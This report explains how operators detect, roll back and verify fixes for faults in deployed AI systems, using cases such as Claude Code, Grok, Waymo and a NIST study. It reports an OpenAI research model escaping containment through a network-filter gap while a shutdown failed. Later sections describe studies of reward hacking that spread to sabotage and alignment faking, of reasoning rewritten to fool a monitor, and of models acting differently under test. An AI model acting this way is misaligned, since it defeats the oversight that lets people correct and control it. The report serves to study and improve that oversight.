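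InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit that used stored sessions instead. Stored logs let an investigator look for a change without reproducing it. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading the code first towards editing it first, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms fit the causes it found.

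### The removal tests

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, its engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A loss of that size is easy to miss. If the true success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a single run of 500 separate tasks on each version would detect the difference only about one time in five. Anthropic has not published the size of its tests. The first set may also have contained no tasks on which long explanations help.

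When staff test many lines on many evaluations, some apparent losses will be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation here because the drop appeared on two models. Anthropic also didn't need to be certain before removing the line. Without it, Claude's answers were somewhat longer, which was a minor drawback if the loss was real.

Removing lines from the faulty version can also reveal faults that adding them to the old version would miss. Suppose instructions A and B are each harmless alone but together reduce the success rate from 80% to 70%. Removing either one from the new prompt restores the 80%, while adding just one to the old prompt has no effect. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes, so testing it alone on an old prompt might have shown no problem.

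Removing one suspected cause at a time fails when two faults can each produce the whole symptom. If a bad document and a bad instruction both make the shop's assistant quote the wrong deadline, removing either one alone leaves the deadline wrong, and staff may wrongly rule out both. If no single removal fixes the answer, they should go back to the last version that worked and reapply the changes in groups.

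When many changes could have caused the fault, testing half of them at a time is faster than testing them one by one. If only one change is the cause, four tests can find it among sixteen, because each test rules out half of those that remain. But if each test is right 90% of the time, the chance that all four are right is only 66%. Before ending the search, staff should put the suspected change back and see whether the fault returns.

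Changing several things at once is a useful stopgap but gives poor evidence about the cause. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the length instructions still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and wrote a script that improved the output. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five failings, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered.

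Anthropic announced these rules for later releases:

- More of its staff will use the exact version that the public gets.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, with tests of what each line does.
- Changes written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that could make Claude less capable will have a soak period, in which it runs for a while before wider release, and will then reach users gradually.
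- The company's automatic code reviewer will see more of the related code. Given enough of it, Opus 4.7 found the March 26 bug afterwards, while Opus 4.6 did not.

The evaluation rule addresses the length limit directly. The soak period and using public versions would probably have helped with the deleted reasoning, if the testers had resumed old sessions and no internal experiment had hidden the fault again. The March 4 change is a harder case, because Anthropic already knew about the loss and misjudged how much its customers would mind. A gradual release with a comparison group might have corrected that judgement sooner.

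### Comparing the corrections

The shop can choose from six kinds of correction. The times in this table are rough and assume staff already have the means to act.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch (a new or changed instruction) | Minutes to hours | Every product that uses that prompt, but the model keeps its tendency | Can change unrelated behaviour | Easy |
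| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Everything in the release | Brings back older faults and loses improvements | Easy while both versions can run |
| Switching off a feature | Minutes | Users of that feature | They lose it, and the fault may persist elsewhere | Easy |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Every use of the new model | High cost and possible new faults | By rollback, if the old weights remain |
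| Restricting use | Hours | Chosen users or tasks | More work for people, and no help for anyone outside the restriction | Easy |
| Full stop | Seconds to minutes | Everyone | No service | Simple to restart, though customers may have left |

While the cause is uncertain, a correction most needs to be quick and reversible, because the first diagnosis may be wrong. Retraining makes sense only after staff know what to change. On Monday, the shop could stop its assistant from deciding refunds. It could then go back to the old version on Tuesday and spend the next month on a lasting correction.

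Prompt patches are tempting because they are quick. The length limit in Claude Code was a patch for Opus 4.7's wordiness, and it also made the older Opus 4.6 worse. When users asked xAI's Grok 4 for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's first. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's announcement that it had "tweaked the prompts" to prevent this. The Decoder reports that the company also meant to correct the behaviour in the model. Using a patch this way is sound as long as somebody is still responsible for correcting the model.

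Withdrawing a patch doesn't always restore the old behaviour. In February 2025, xAI changed Grok's prompt to stop it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder found that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the change, and suspects that the company had also adjusted the model or its output. New search results or an unrelated model update could have had the same effect, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

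A rollback brings back the problem the withdrawn change was meant to solve. When Anthropic returned to high reasoning effort, it accepted the long waits again. A rollback also cannot undo the system's effects on the outside world. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" during the July 8 incident, and the name became a meme. When people later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the meme and repeated the name.

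Switching off one feature works best when the fault is confined to it. OpenAI's removal of the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of goblins in ChatGPT but did not change the habit in models already in training. xAI's switch-off in July fit the fault better. According to the company's full statement, reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, staff disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 PM on July 8, and the fault never affected the company's other products.

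Withdrawing a whole model can harm people who rely on it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they had grown attached to it. Sam Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and within a week paying users had GPT-4o back. OpenAI removed the model as part of a product launch, not in response to drift, but a company that withdraws a faulty model would face the same reaction. The protests aren't evidence that GPT-4o behaved better, since users can become attached to a model because it flatters them. A notice period and a way to keep old conversations would reduce the disruption, though a company may have to skip the notice if the model is dangerous.

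### What a rollback needs in advance

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly, probably in part because it had kept offering the model through its API. An operator that deletes the old version on launch day cannot go back to it.

To restore the old version, the shop needs the model's weights, the earlier system prompt, the software that assembled the prompt, the tool definitions, the search index and the safety filters. The shop should save these as one set, because an old prompt may otherwise refer to a tool that no longer exists. If the shop rents its model, it should check that the provider will still offer the earlier snapshot for as long as the shop might need it.

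The old version also needs servers to run on. Suppose a company needs 40 servers to handle all its traffic and has moved 36 of them to the new version. If it can reload six servers at a time without interrupting service, and each group takes 20 minutes, the rollback takes two hours. Keeping 36 spare servers loaded with the old version would cut this to minutes but nearly double the number of servers. Many operators could compromise by keeping the spare servers for only the first few days after a release. OpenAI's cautious rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours, so other parts of a rollback sometimes take longer than loading the old version.

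A rollback can be dangerous if the old version misreads data that the new version stored. Suppose the shop's new assistant marks some orders "partly refunded". The old assistant recognises only "refunded" and "not refunded", so after a rollback it reads the new label as "not refunded" and pays those customers again. The usual precaution is to release the change in two stages. The first version can read the new label but doesn't write it, and the second version starts writing it a few weeks later. If the second version goes wrong, the first can safely take over.

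A preset trigger for rolling back a release avoids a debate after each alarm. The shop might decide that the person on duty will roll back immediately, and investigate afterwards, if either its fixed limit or its CUSUM raises an alarm within two weeks of a release. With the settings described earlier, the two charts together give a false alarm about once in 200 days, so the shop would rarely undo a good release. The shop should name both a person responsible and a deputy, because alarms also go off at weekends.

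The shop can find out whether these preparations work only by rehearsing them. It can move 1% of its traffic to the old version every month and time how long that takes. A rollback that worked in January can fail in March because someone has changed a password, a tool or a database. At OpenAI, an untested automatic shutdown failed on September 20, 2026, after a research model used a gap in the network filters to contact a chatbot outside its restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. After the shutdown failed, the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a fresh run.

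### A halt system

Some faults are serious enough to justify stopping a system before anyone understands them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that halts its research models. Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps:

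1. A monitoring model reads the research model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it can send the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses.

The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

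If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed. It prevents a model from running without a working off switch, but it also takes the whole system offline whenever the switch fails. An off switch that works 99.9% of the time would take the shop's assistant offline for almost nine hours a year. During such an outage, the shop might reasonably prefer to block refunds but let the assistant keep answering questions about opening hours.

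The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitor decides to stop the job. In the September escape, detection and acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, so even a halt that worked perfectly would have left the model running for about 19 minutes, instead of nearly three hours. The figure also applies only to research models. OpenAI handles its public products separately, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes Control Room as a system for stopping research models. An operator of a public chatbot should measure its own stopping time before relying on a similar number.

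### How many people a fault reaches

The amount of use a fault affects before its correction is the exposure:

exposure = affected traffic per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to correct)

Suppose an update to the shop's phone app raises the assistant's error rate from 5% to 8%. The app handles 2,000 conversations a day. The CUSUM takes four days to raise an alarm, staff take three days to agree on a rollback, and the rollback takes one day. The exposure over those eight days is 16,000 conversations, and the extra three percentage points amount to 480 more wrong answers than usual.

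| Improvement | Days to detect, decide and correct | Exposure | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 + 1 | 16,000 | 480 |
| An alarm that is twice as fast | 2 + 3 + 1 | 12,000 | 360 |
| A preset trigger | 4 + 0 + 1 | 10,000 | 300 |
| A preset trigger and a rehearsed rollback | 4 + 0 + 0.1 | 8,200 | 246 |

In this example, the shop gains more by making the decision in advance than by making its alarm twice as fast. Grok's fault in July 2025 was live for 16 hours, from late evening until the following afternoon. xAI staff noticed the bad answers in the morning, so some of the exposure came after detection.

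The same figures help the shop decide whether to act on an unconfirmed alarm. If the fault is real, an immediate rollback prevents the 180 extra wrong answers that customers would receive during three days of discussion. At $20 each, those answers would cost the shop $3,600. If an unnecessary rollback would cost $500, rolling back immediately is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 500/3,600, or about 14%.

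A canary release, which gives an update to a small share of traffic first, reduces the number of conversations a fault affects. If the shop finds the fault with its daily probes, releasing the update to 10% of users cuts that number from 16,000 to 1,600. The reduction is smaller if the shop has to find the fault by scoring customers' conversations, because collecting the same evidence from a tenth of the traffic takes ten times as long. Suppose detection needs 8,000 affected conversations. At full traffic, detection takes four days, and the fault affects another 8,000 conversations during the four days of decision and correction. At 10% of traffic, detection takes 40 days, and the decision and correction add only 800 conversations, for a total of 8,800. The canary release then reduces exposure only during the decision and correction, and a preset trigger could do nearly as much.

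### Corrections that overshoot

Late measurements cause a second problem when staff correct a system through repeated small adjustments, such as making its instructions slightly stricter or more lenient. Staff may keep adjusting it after the error is gone.

Suppose the assistant normally refuses 30% of refund requests and then starts to refuse 40%, an error of 10 points. Each week staff adjust its instructions to remove a fraction *g* of the latest error they know about, which is *d* weeks old:

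next week's error = this week's error − *g* × (the error *d* weeks ago)

With *g* = 0.8 they try to remove 80% of the measured error each time. The table gives the true error in points, where a negative number means the assistant refuses too few requests. The last column is for staff who make the same large corrections but only every three weeks.

| Week | *g* = 0.8, *d* = 1 | *g* = 0.8, *d* = 2 | *g* = 0.3, *d* = 2 | *g* = 0.8, *d* = 2, every third week |
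|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | −7.6 | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | −2.8 | −14 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.3 | −15.6 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 5.5 | −10.8 | −2.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.4 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 12.9 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | −3.8 | 21.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| 11 | −2.6 | 21.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 10.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

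The error swings back and forth but shrinks with a delay of one week, while the same corrections make each swing larger with a delay of two weeks. By week 3 the assistant is nearly right, but staff are still reading the figure of 10 from week 1 and subtract another 8 points. By week 10 the assistant refuses more than half of all requests, which is worse than when they started.

The corrections settle only if *g* is below 2 sin(π/(2(2*d* + 1))). At this limit, the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking. If the swing advances by an angle *θ* each week, the equation above holds only when *θ* = π/(2*d* + 1) and *g* = 2 sin(*θ*/2). The limit is 1 for a delay of one week, 0.62 for two, 0.45 for three and 0.21 for seven, so a *g* of 0.8 is safe at *d* = 1 but too large at *d* = 2. At the limit, a full swing takes 4*d* + 2 weeks, or ten weeks at *d* = 2. If the shop's refusal rate rises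 and falls over roughly that period, its own corrections are a likely cause.

In a real system, the swings can't grow for ever, because a refusal rate can't fall below zero. Staff also rarely know how many points a new sentence in the prompt will remove from that rate. If they underestimate its effect, the true *g* is larger than they intended, which is a reason to stay well below the limit.

Smaller weekly corrections are safe but slow. In this example, it works better to make one large correction and then leave the assistant alone until staff can measure the correction's effect. This brings the error down to 0.4 points by week 6, as the last column shows. If customers can't wait that long, the shop can have people make refund decisions in the meantime. It can also shorten the delay by judging each adjustment with the next morning's probes instead of complaints that take two weeks to arrive.

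## Checking that a correction worked

Releasing a fix shows only that staff changed something. For the fix to work, the new version has to reach every copy of the system and remove the cause staff meant to fix, and that cause has to account for the failures people saw. The shop might, for example, fix a real problem with dates when most of the wrong answers came from an outdated policy page.

The natural check is to wait and see whether the failures stop, but the wait often has to be longer than people expect.

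### How long a quiet spell has to last

Suppose a system breaks a rule twice a week on average, and the first week after a fix passes without a violation. If violations happen independently and the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the number expected at the old rate. For one week, *m* is 2 and the chance is 13.5%, so about one useless fix in seven would still be followed by a clean first week. For two weeks, the chance falls to 1.8%.

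| Rate before the fix | Chance of one clean week if nothing changed | Chance of two | Clean weeks needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a week | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 a week | 22% | 5.0% | 2 |
| 1 every two weeks | 61% | 37% | 6 |

Staff should wait until the old rate would have produced three failures on average. If the correction hasn't worked, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−3), or about 5%, which is the figure used in the last column. The wait is longer if failures come in clusters. If both weekly violations usually happen on the same morning at the same spot, they count as one event, and the chance of a clean week is 37% even without any improvement.

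The 13.5% is the chance of a clean week if the fix did nothing. The chance that the fix did nothing, given a clean week, is different because it also depends on how often such fixes work. If half of them work completely and the rest do nothing, that chance is 12%. If only one in five works, it is 35%.

Partial improvements take much longer to confirm. To check whether a fix has cut violations from two a week to one, staff could watch for ten weeks and accept the fix if they see twelve or fewer. An unchanged system would pass this test 4% of the time, and an improved one 79%.

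### Counting the chances to fail

A week can also be quiet because the system had few chances to fail, so counting encounters is better than counting weeks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean encounters, staff can put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

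| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Encounters needed to put it below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

Staff have to choose the number of encounters in advance. If they keep extending the test after each failure until the system passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, for the same reason that a daily significance test gives too many false alarms.

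### Waymo's cars and Austin's school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025 it tried to correct a known fault in how they behaved around stopped school buses, but violations continued. Drivers travelling in either direction generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended.

Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The report traces the fault to a software release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could then treat the car as blocking the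 bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule.

The Austin school district was meanwhile collecting videos from cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated November 20, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. The district complained that five of the violations happened after November 5, when Waymo had written to say that software updates were in place. It demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs, and Waymo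 refused.

But the rollout was staged, starting on November 5 and ending on November 17. The 19 violations all happened by November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five cars may therefore still have had the old software. The district's letter said the updates were neither working as intended nor arriving quickly enough, but at that point only the complaint about speed had good support.

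A staged rollout can test a fix because the old and new versions run at the same time. Suppose half the cars had the update when those five violations happened. If all five involved cars without it, that would be decent evidence for the fix, since a useless update would give that result only 1 time in 32. Waymo's filing doesn't list which version each car was running.

Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to hold a recall. By then every car had had the update for 15 days, including Thanksgiving week. If Austin's schools closed that week, about six of those days were school days, and there would have been a 17% chance of six school days without an illegal pass even if the update had changed nothing. Waymo also had data from other cities, which it hasn't published. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall,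 it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles but brought no new software. Its remedy was the update that Waymo had finished installing on November 17 and reported to the regulator three weeks later. The update and the recall were therefore one failed attempt at a fix, although Koopman counts them as two in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

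### The violations after the update

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that on December 19 a Waymo car went through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

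The best-documented incident happened at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, on a road with two lanes in each direction. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, gives a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
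2. Three other cars drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car went past.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The investigation continues, and the board has not yet named a probable cause. Two days later another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

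The November update changed how the software chooses between staying stopped and moving out of the way. Even if it had worked perfectly on January 12, the violation would still have happened, because the car stopped and then followed a remote worker's wrong answer. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success. Waymo needed to test the whole system, including the remote workers, and count a success only if the car stayed stopped until the stop arm folded in.

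Earlier evidence had suggested that the diagnosis was incomplete. Koopman notes that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, which Waymo's explanation doesn't cover. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts three months before the faulty release. In its filing, Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the same date. So either at least seven of Austin's violations had another cause, or Waymo had not yet linked them to this fault.

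Seven violations in twelve weeks is about 0.6 a week. At that rate, if the update completely removed the diagnosed fault and changed nothing else, Austin should have seen seven or eight more in the next 13 school weeks, and it saw about six. This rough calculation suggests that the update may have worked as designed, and that the engineers had diagnosed only part of the problem.

### How many encounters lie behind the counts

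Neither Waymo nor the district has published how many stopped buses the cars met in Austin. The only public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, whom Blad quotes as saying the cars safely pass through "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. It isn't clear whether that includes buses with their lights off, which don't test the fault.

The table shows what the Austin counts would mean under some assumptions. It takes "thousands" to mean 3,000 a week. It assigns 200 of those to Austin because Koopman puts the fleet there at about 200 cars, or one in fifteen of those recalled. It leaves out three weeks for Thanksgiving and Christmas and eleven for the summer.

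| Period | School weeks | Violations | Encounters | Violations per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 12 | 19 | 2,400 | 7.9 |
| November 17, 2025 to March 9, 2026 | 13 | about 6 | 2,600 | 2.3 |
| April 1 to November 9, 2026 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 | below 0.75 |

The second row uses the 25 tickets that Austin had issued by March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The third row relies on Waymo's own statement that it has received no citations since March.

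If the violation rate had not changed in November, there would have been less than a 1% chance of so few of the 25 violations coming after the update. The drop is therefore probably real, unless the cars encountered fewer buses. That seems unlikely, since Waymo had recently expanded its Austin service area.

Even the third row's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high. At 3,000 encounters a week nationwide, it would mean three illegal passes every week. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass a stopped bus less than once a year, Waymo would need three years without an illegal pass, however many buses the cars meet. That is too long to wait, so for rare and serious failures most of the evidence has to come from simulation and from staged tests that recreate the known incidents.

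Comparisons with human drivers also lack a rate per encounter. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and on January 12 five other vehicles passed the same bus. Koopman divides 24 violations by 200 cars to get 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Waymo claims to do better than people but does not publish a rate per encounter.

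Koopman has a better point about repeat offences. Austin's police reported that about 98% of the drivers who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second, but an assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune that "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket changes one driver's behaviour, whereas all Waymo cars run similar software that changes only when engineers correct it.

### The regulator's second inquiry

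NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA replaced it on November 6, 2026, with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

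NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the November 17 remedy doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before that date. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query, the period afterwards had about 35 school weeks. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would fall in the later period. That share would still be more than half unless the rate dropped by about three-quarters. The statement is therefore consistent with a large improvement or with none, but it does show that incidents continued after a remedy that was supposed to end them.

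Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Those seven months include the summer holiday, so they contain only about 20 school weeks. Austin's schools were about to reopen on August 17, when Aldis (2026) wrote *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*. At the previous winter's rate, Austin would have expected nine violations in those 20 weeks, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 10,000. At half that rate, the chance would be 1%. If Waymo's statement is accurate and Austin has kept ticketing as before, something has improved there since March, probably through changes made after the November update.

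Citations undercount incidents, though, because each one requires a camera or a witness, and police who write the ticket. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but many districts have none, and the first event that Waymo identified never led to a citation. Citations also arrive late, so any count of them will understate violations in the most recent week. When the district wrote on November 20, it had learned of three of the 19 violations within the previous two days, although those three were at least six days old.

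Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over a newer fault, after eleven cases in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. This time it is keeping the cars off freeways because the final fix isn't ready (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). This restriction is much easier to verify than a repair, since route logs show at once whether a car has been on a freeway. Koopman had proposed the same approach for the school bus fault, with Waymo's cars avoiding school buses until the company could prove that the fault was gone.

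### Corrections that repair the test

A correction can also remove a fault from the tests but not from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a language model that had learned to cheat for reward on programming tasks. The model then misbehaved in six other evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to share its developers' aims. Further safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chats made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked as an agent.

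The extra training and the chat tests used the same kind of prompt, so the tests mostly measured whether the model had learned to handle such prompts. Anyone who checked the correction only with chats would have released the model. Waymo's session in the parking lot may have had a similar limit, as there was no traffic overtaking a bus and no rushed worker in Michigan.

Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can have the same result. Baker and colleagues (2025) did this with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. The model began writing reasoning that looked innocent, so the monitor caught fewer cases even though the behaviour had not improved.

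A small change in the format of a test prompt can also affect how often a fault appears. Dickson (2025) trained nine open models on insecure code and got misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. Asking for the answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. An acceptance test that uses only plain questions could therefore underestimate by half how often the fault appears in structured output.

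Later work suggests that no single extra check will catch every case. In MacDiarmid's experiment, 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses combined harmful reasoning with a harmless final answer, so reading the reasoning would have exposed many of them. It would have exposed little in Kaplan's drifted model, whose reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. The fault in that model appeared when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

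Developers who have access to a model's internal activations can use another check. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had deliberately trained the model to do this, it isn't clear how well the method would work on a model that had learned to recognise tests some other way.

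Operators without that access can at least test the fix on examples they didn't use to write it. If the shop has 40 conversations in which its assistant quoted the wrong deadline, staff can use 20 to write the correction and keep the other 20 for testing. If the assistant then passes all of the first 20 but only 12 of the others, it has probably learned to handle those examples without fully learning the policy.

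### An acceptance procedure

Suppose the shop's assistant has 60 conversations a week about final-sale goods, which can't be returned, and promises a refund in 3% of them. That is 1.8 wrong promises a week on average.

1. Set the criterion before writing the fix. The shop decides what counts as a failure, how to count conversations, and what rate it will accept, say 0.5%. By the rule of three, that takes 600 clean conversations, or 950 if it plans to allow one failure. Staff also go through the known failures and mark which ones the suspected cause explains. If it explains only 12 of 19, they should look for a second cause before they release anything.

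2. Confirm delivery. Staff check which version the website, the phone app and every server are running. The watch period starts when the last of them has the fix.

3. Repeat the conditions that failed, on both versions. The old version should still fail. If it passes, the test can't detect the fault, and a pass by the new version means nothing.

4. Test in new conditions. These include other products and wordings, long conversations, each reasoning setting in use, and any case that the assistant passes to a person. The shop judges the result that the customer gets, whoever caused it.

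5. Watch real use. Two clean weeks would be good evidence of some improvement, since the old rate would produce them only 2.7% of the time. But it takes ten clean weeks to collect the 600 conversations that show the rate is below 0.5%. The shop can run 600 different probes in a day, though they only stand in for what customers ask. It might release the fix after the probes pass, have a person approve refunds on final-sale goods for the first two weeks, and close the case after ten. Weeks with few customers count for less, and the shop waits for late complaints before it calls a week clean. If the assistant fails more often than the plan allows, the person goes back to approving these refunds and the search for the cause resumes.

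6. Check for new faults, starting with the opposite of the old one. An assistant that has learned to refuse final-sale refunds may begin to refuse valid ones. Waymo's correction made its cars less willing to move out of the way, so Waymo would need to check that they don't block buses or ambulances more often. (A Waymo car did block an ambulance in Austin on March 1, 2026, according to The Texas Tribune, though nothing connects that with the update.) The shop should also rerun its whole baseline, because retraining in particular can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the fix. A result of "no significant change" needs a margin of error. If the assistant gets 5% of 1,000 other questions wrong both before and after the fix, its true error rate could still have risen by almost two points. If that is more than the shop can tolerate, it has to ask more questions before accepting the fix.

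## Who watches, who may act, and what the law requires

Each step of that procedure needs a person who sees the right evidence and has the authority to act on it. With most AI products, the people who see the evidence are not the people who have the authority, and they often work at different companies.

### How a signal gets lost between people

| | What they see | What they don't see | What they can change |
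|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Updates to the model, and traffic from many businesses | Each business's policies, and what happened to the customer | The model and its servers |
| The shop | Its own instructions, documents and complaints | Changes to the model, and other businesses' complaints | Its instructions, and which model it rents |
| The customer | One answer and its consequences | Whether anyone else got the same answer | Nothing |

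Suppose an update to the model raises the error rate from 5% to 8% at 20 shops, and each shop checks 50 answers a week. One shop normally finds two or three wrong answers and now finds four, which is within the usual weekly variation. Together, the 20 shops find 80 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 50, which is more than four standard deviations above normal. The developer could detect the change within a week, but only if the shops send it their counts. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them monitor that use and report it. Privacy law and contracts often prevent businesses from sharing conversations, but businesses can usually share error counts.

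Warnings also get lost inside a company. Suppose a support worker at the shop notices a wrong promise about refunds. The warning goes to a supervisor, then a product manager, then an engineer, then a director who can approve a rollback. If each of the four hand-offs has an 80% chance of succeeding, the director hears about the problem only 41% of the time. If each takes a day, the faulty phone app in the earlier example gives another 240 wrong answers before the director hears.

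### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one with 157 people. They put the total attendance at over 250, though the figures they list add up to 216. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
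|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The refund probes |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Error rates on each server |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality answers | Whether customers understand the refund policy |
| Security | Whether people can attack or misuse the system | Attempts to trick the assistant into a refund |
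| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of customers get worse treatment |

A fault in one category may be easiest to find by monitoring another. Anthropic's three faults of 2025 made answers worse, which is a functionality problem, but their causes were in the infrastructure. Operational monitoring got less attention than most other kinds, both at the workshops and in the papers.

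Several complaints from the workshops match failures in the earlier cases. Attendees asked whether operators had recorded any performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds for triggering a review or a correction. They also had trouble with logs scattered across many machines and services. At the shop, one refund might leave records on the website, at the model's provider and in the payment system, and staff can't connect them unless all three store the same request number.

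Some attendees pointed out that vendors have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for, and that companies gain little by reporting incidents. Others described hiring and approval procedures so slow that a study of real users could take months to start. Some were also unsure what should happen after a monitor found something. One saw no clear plan for anomalies, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

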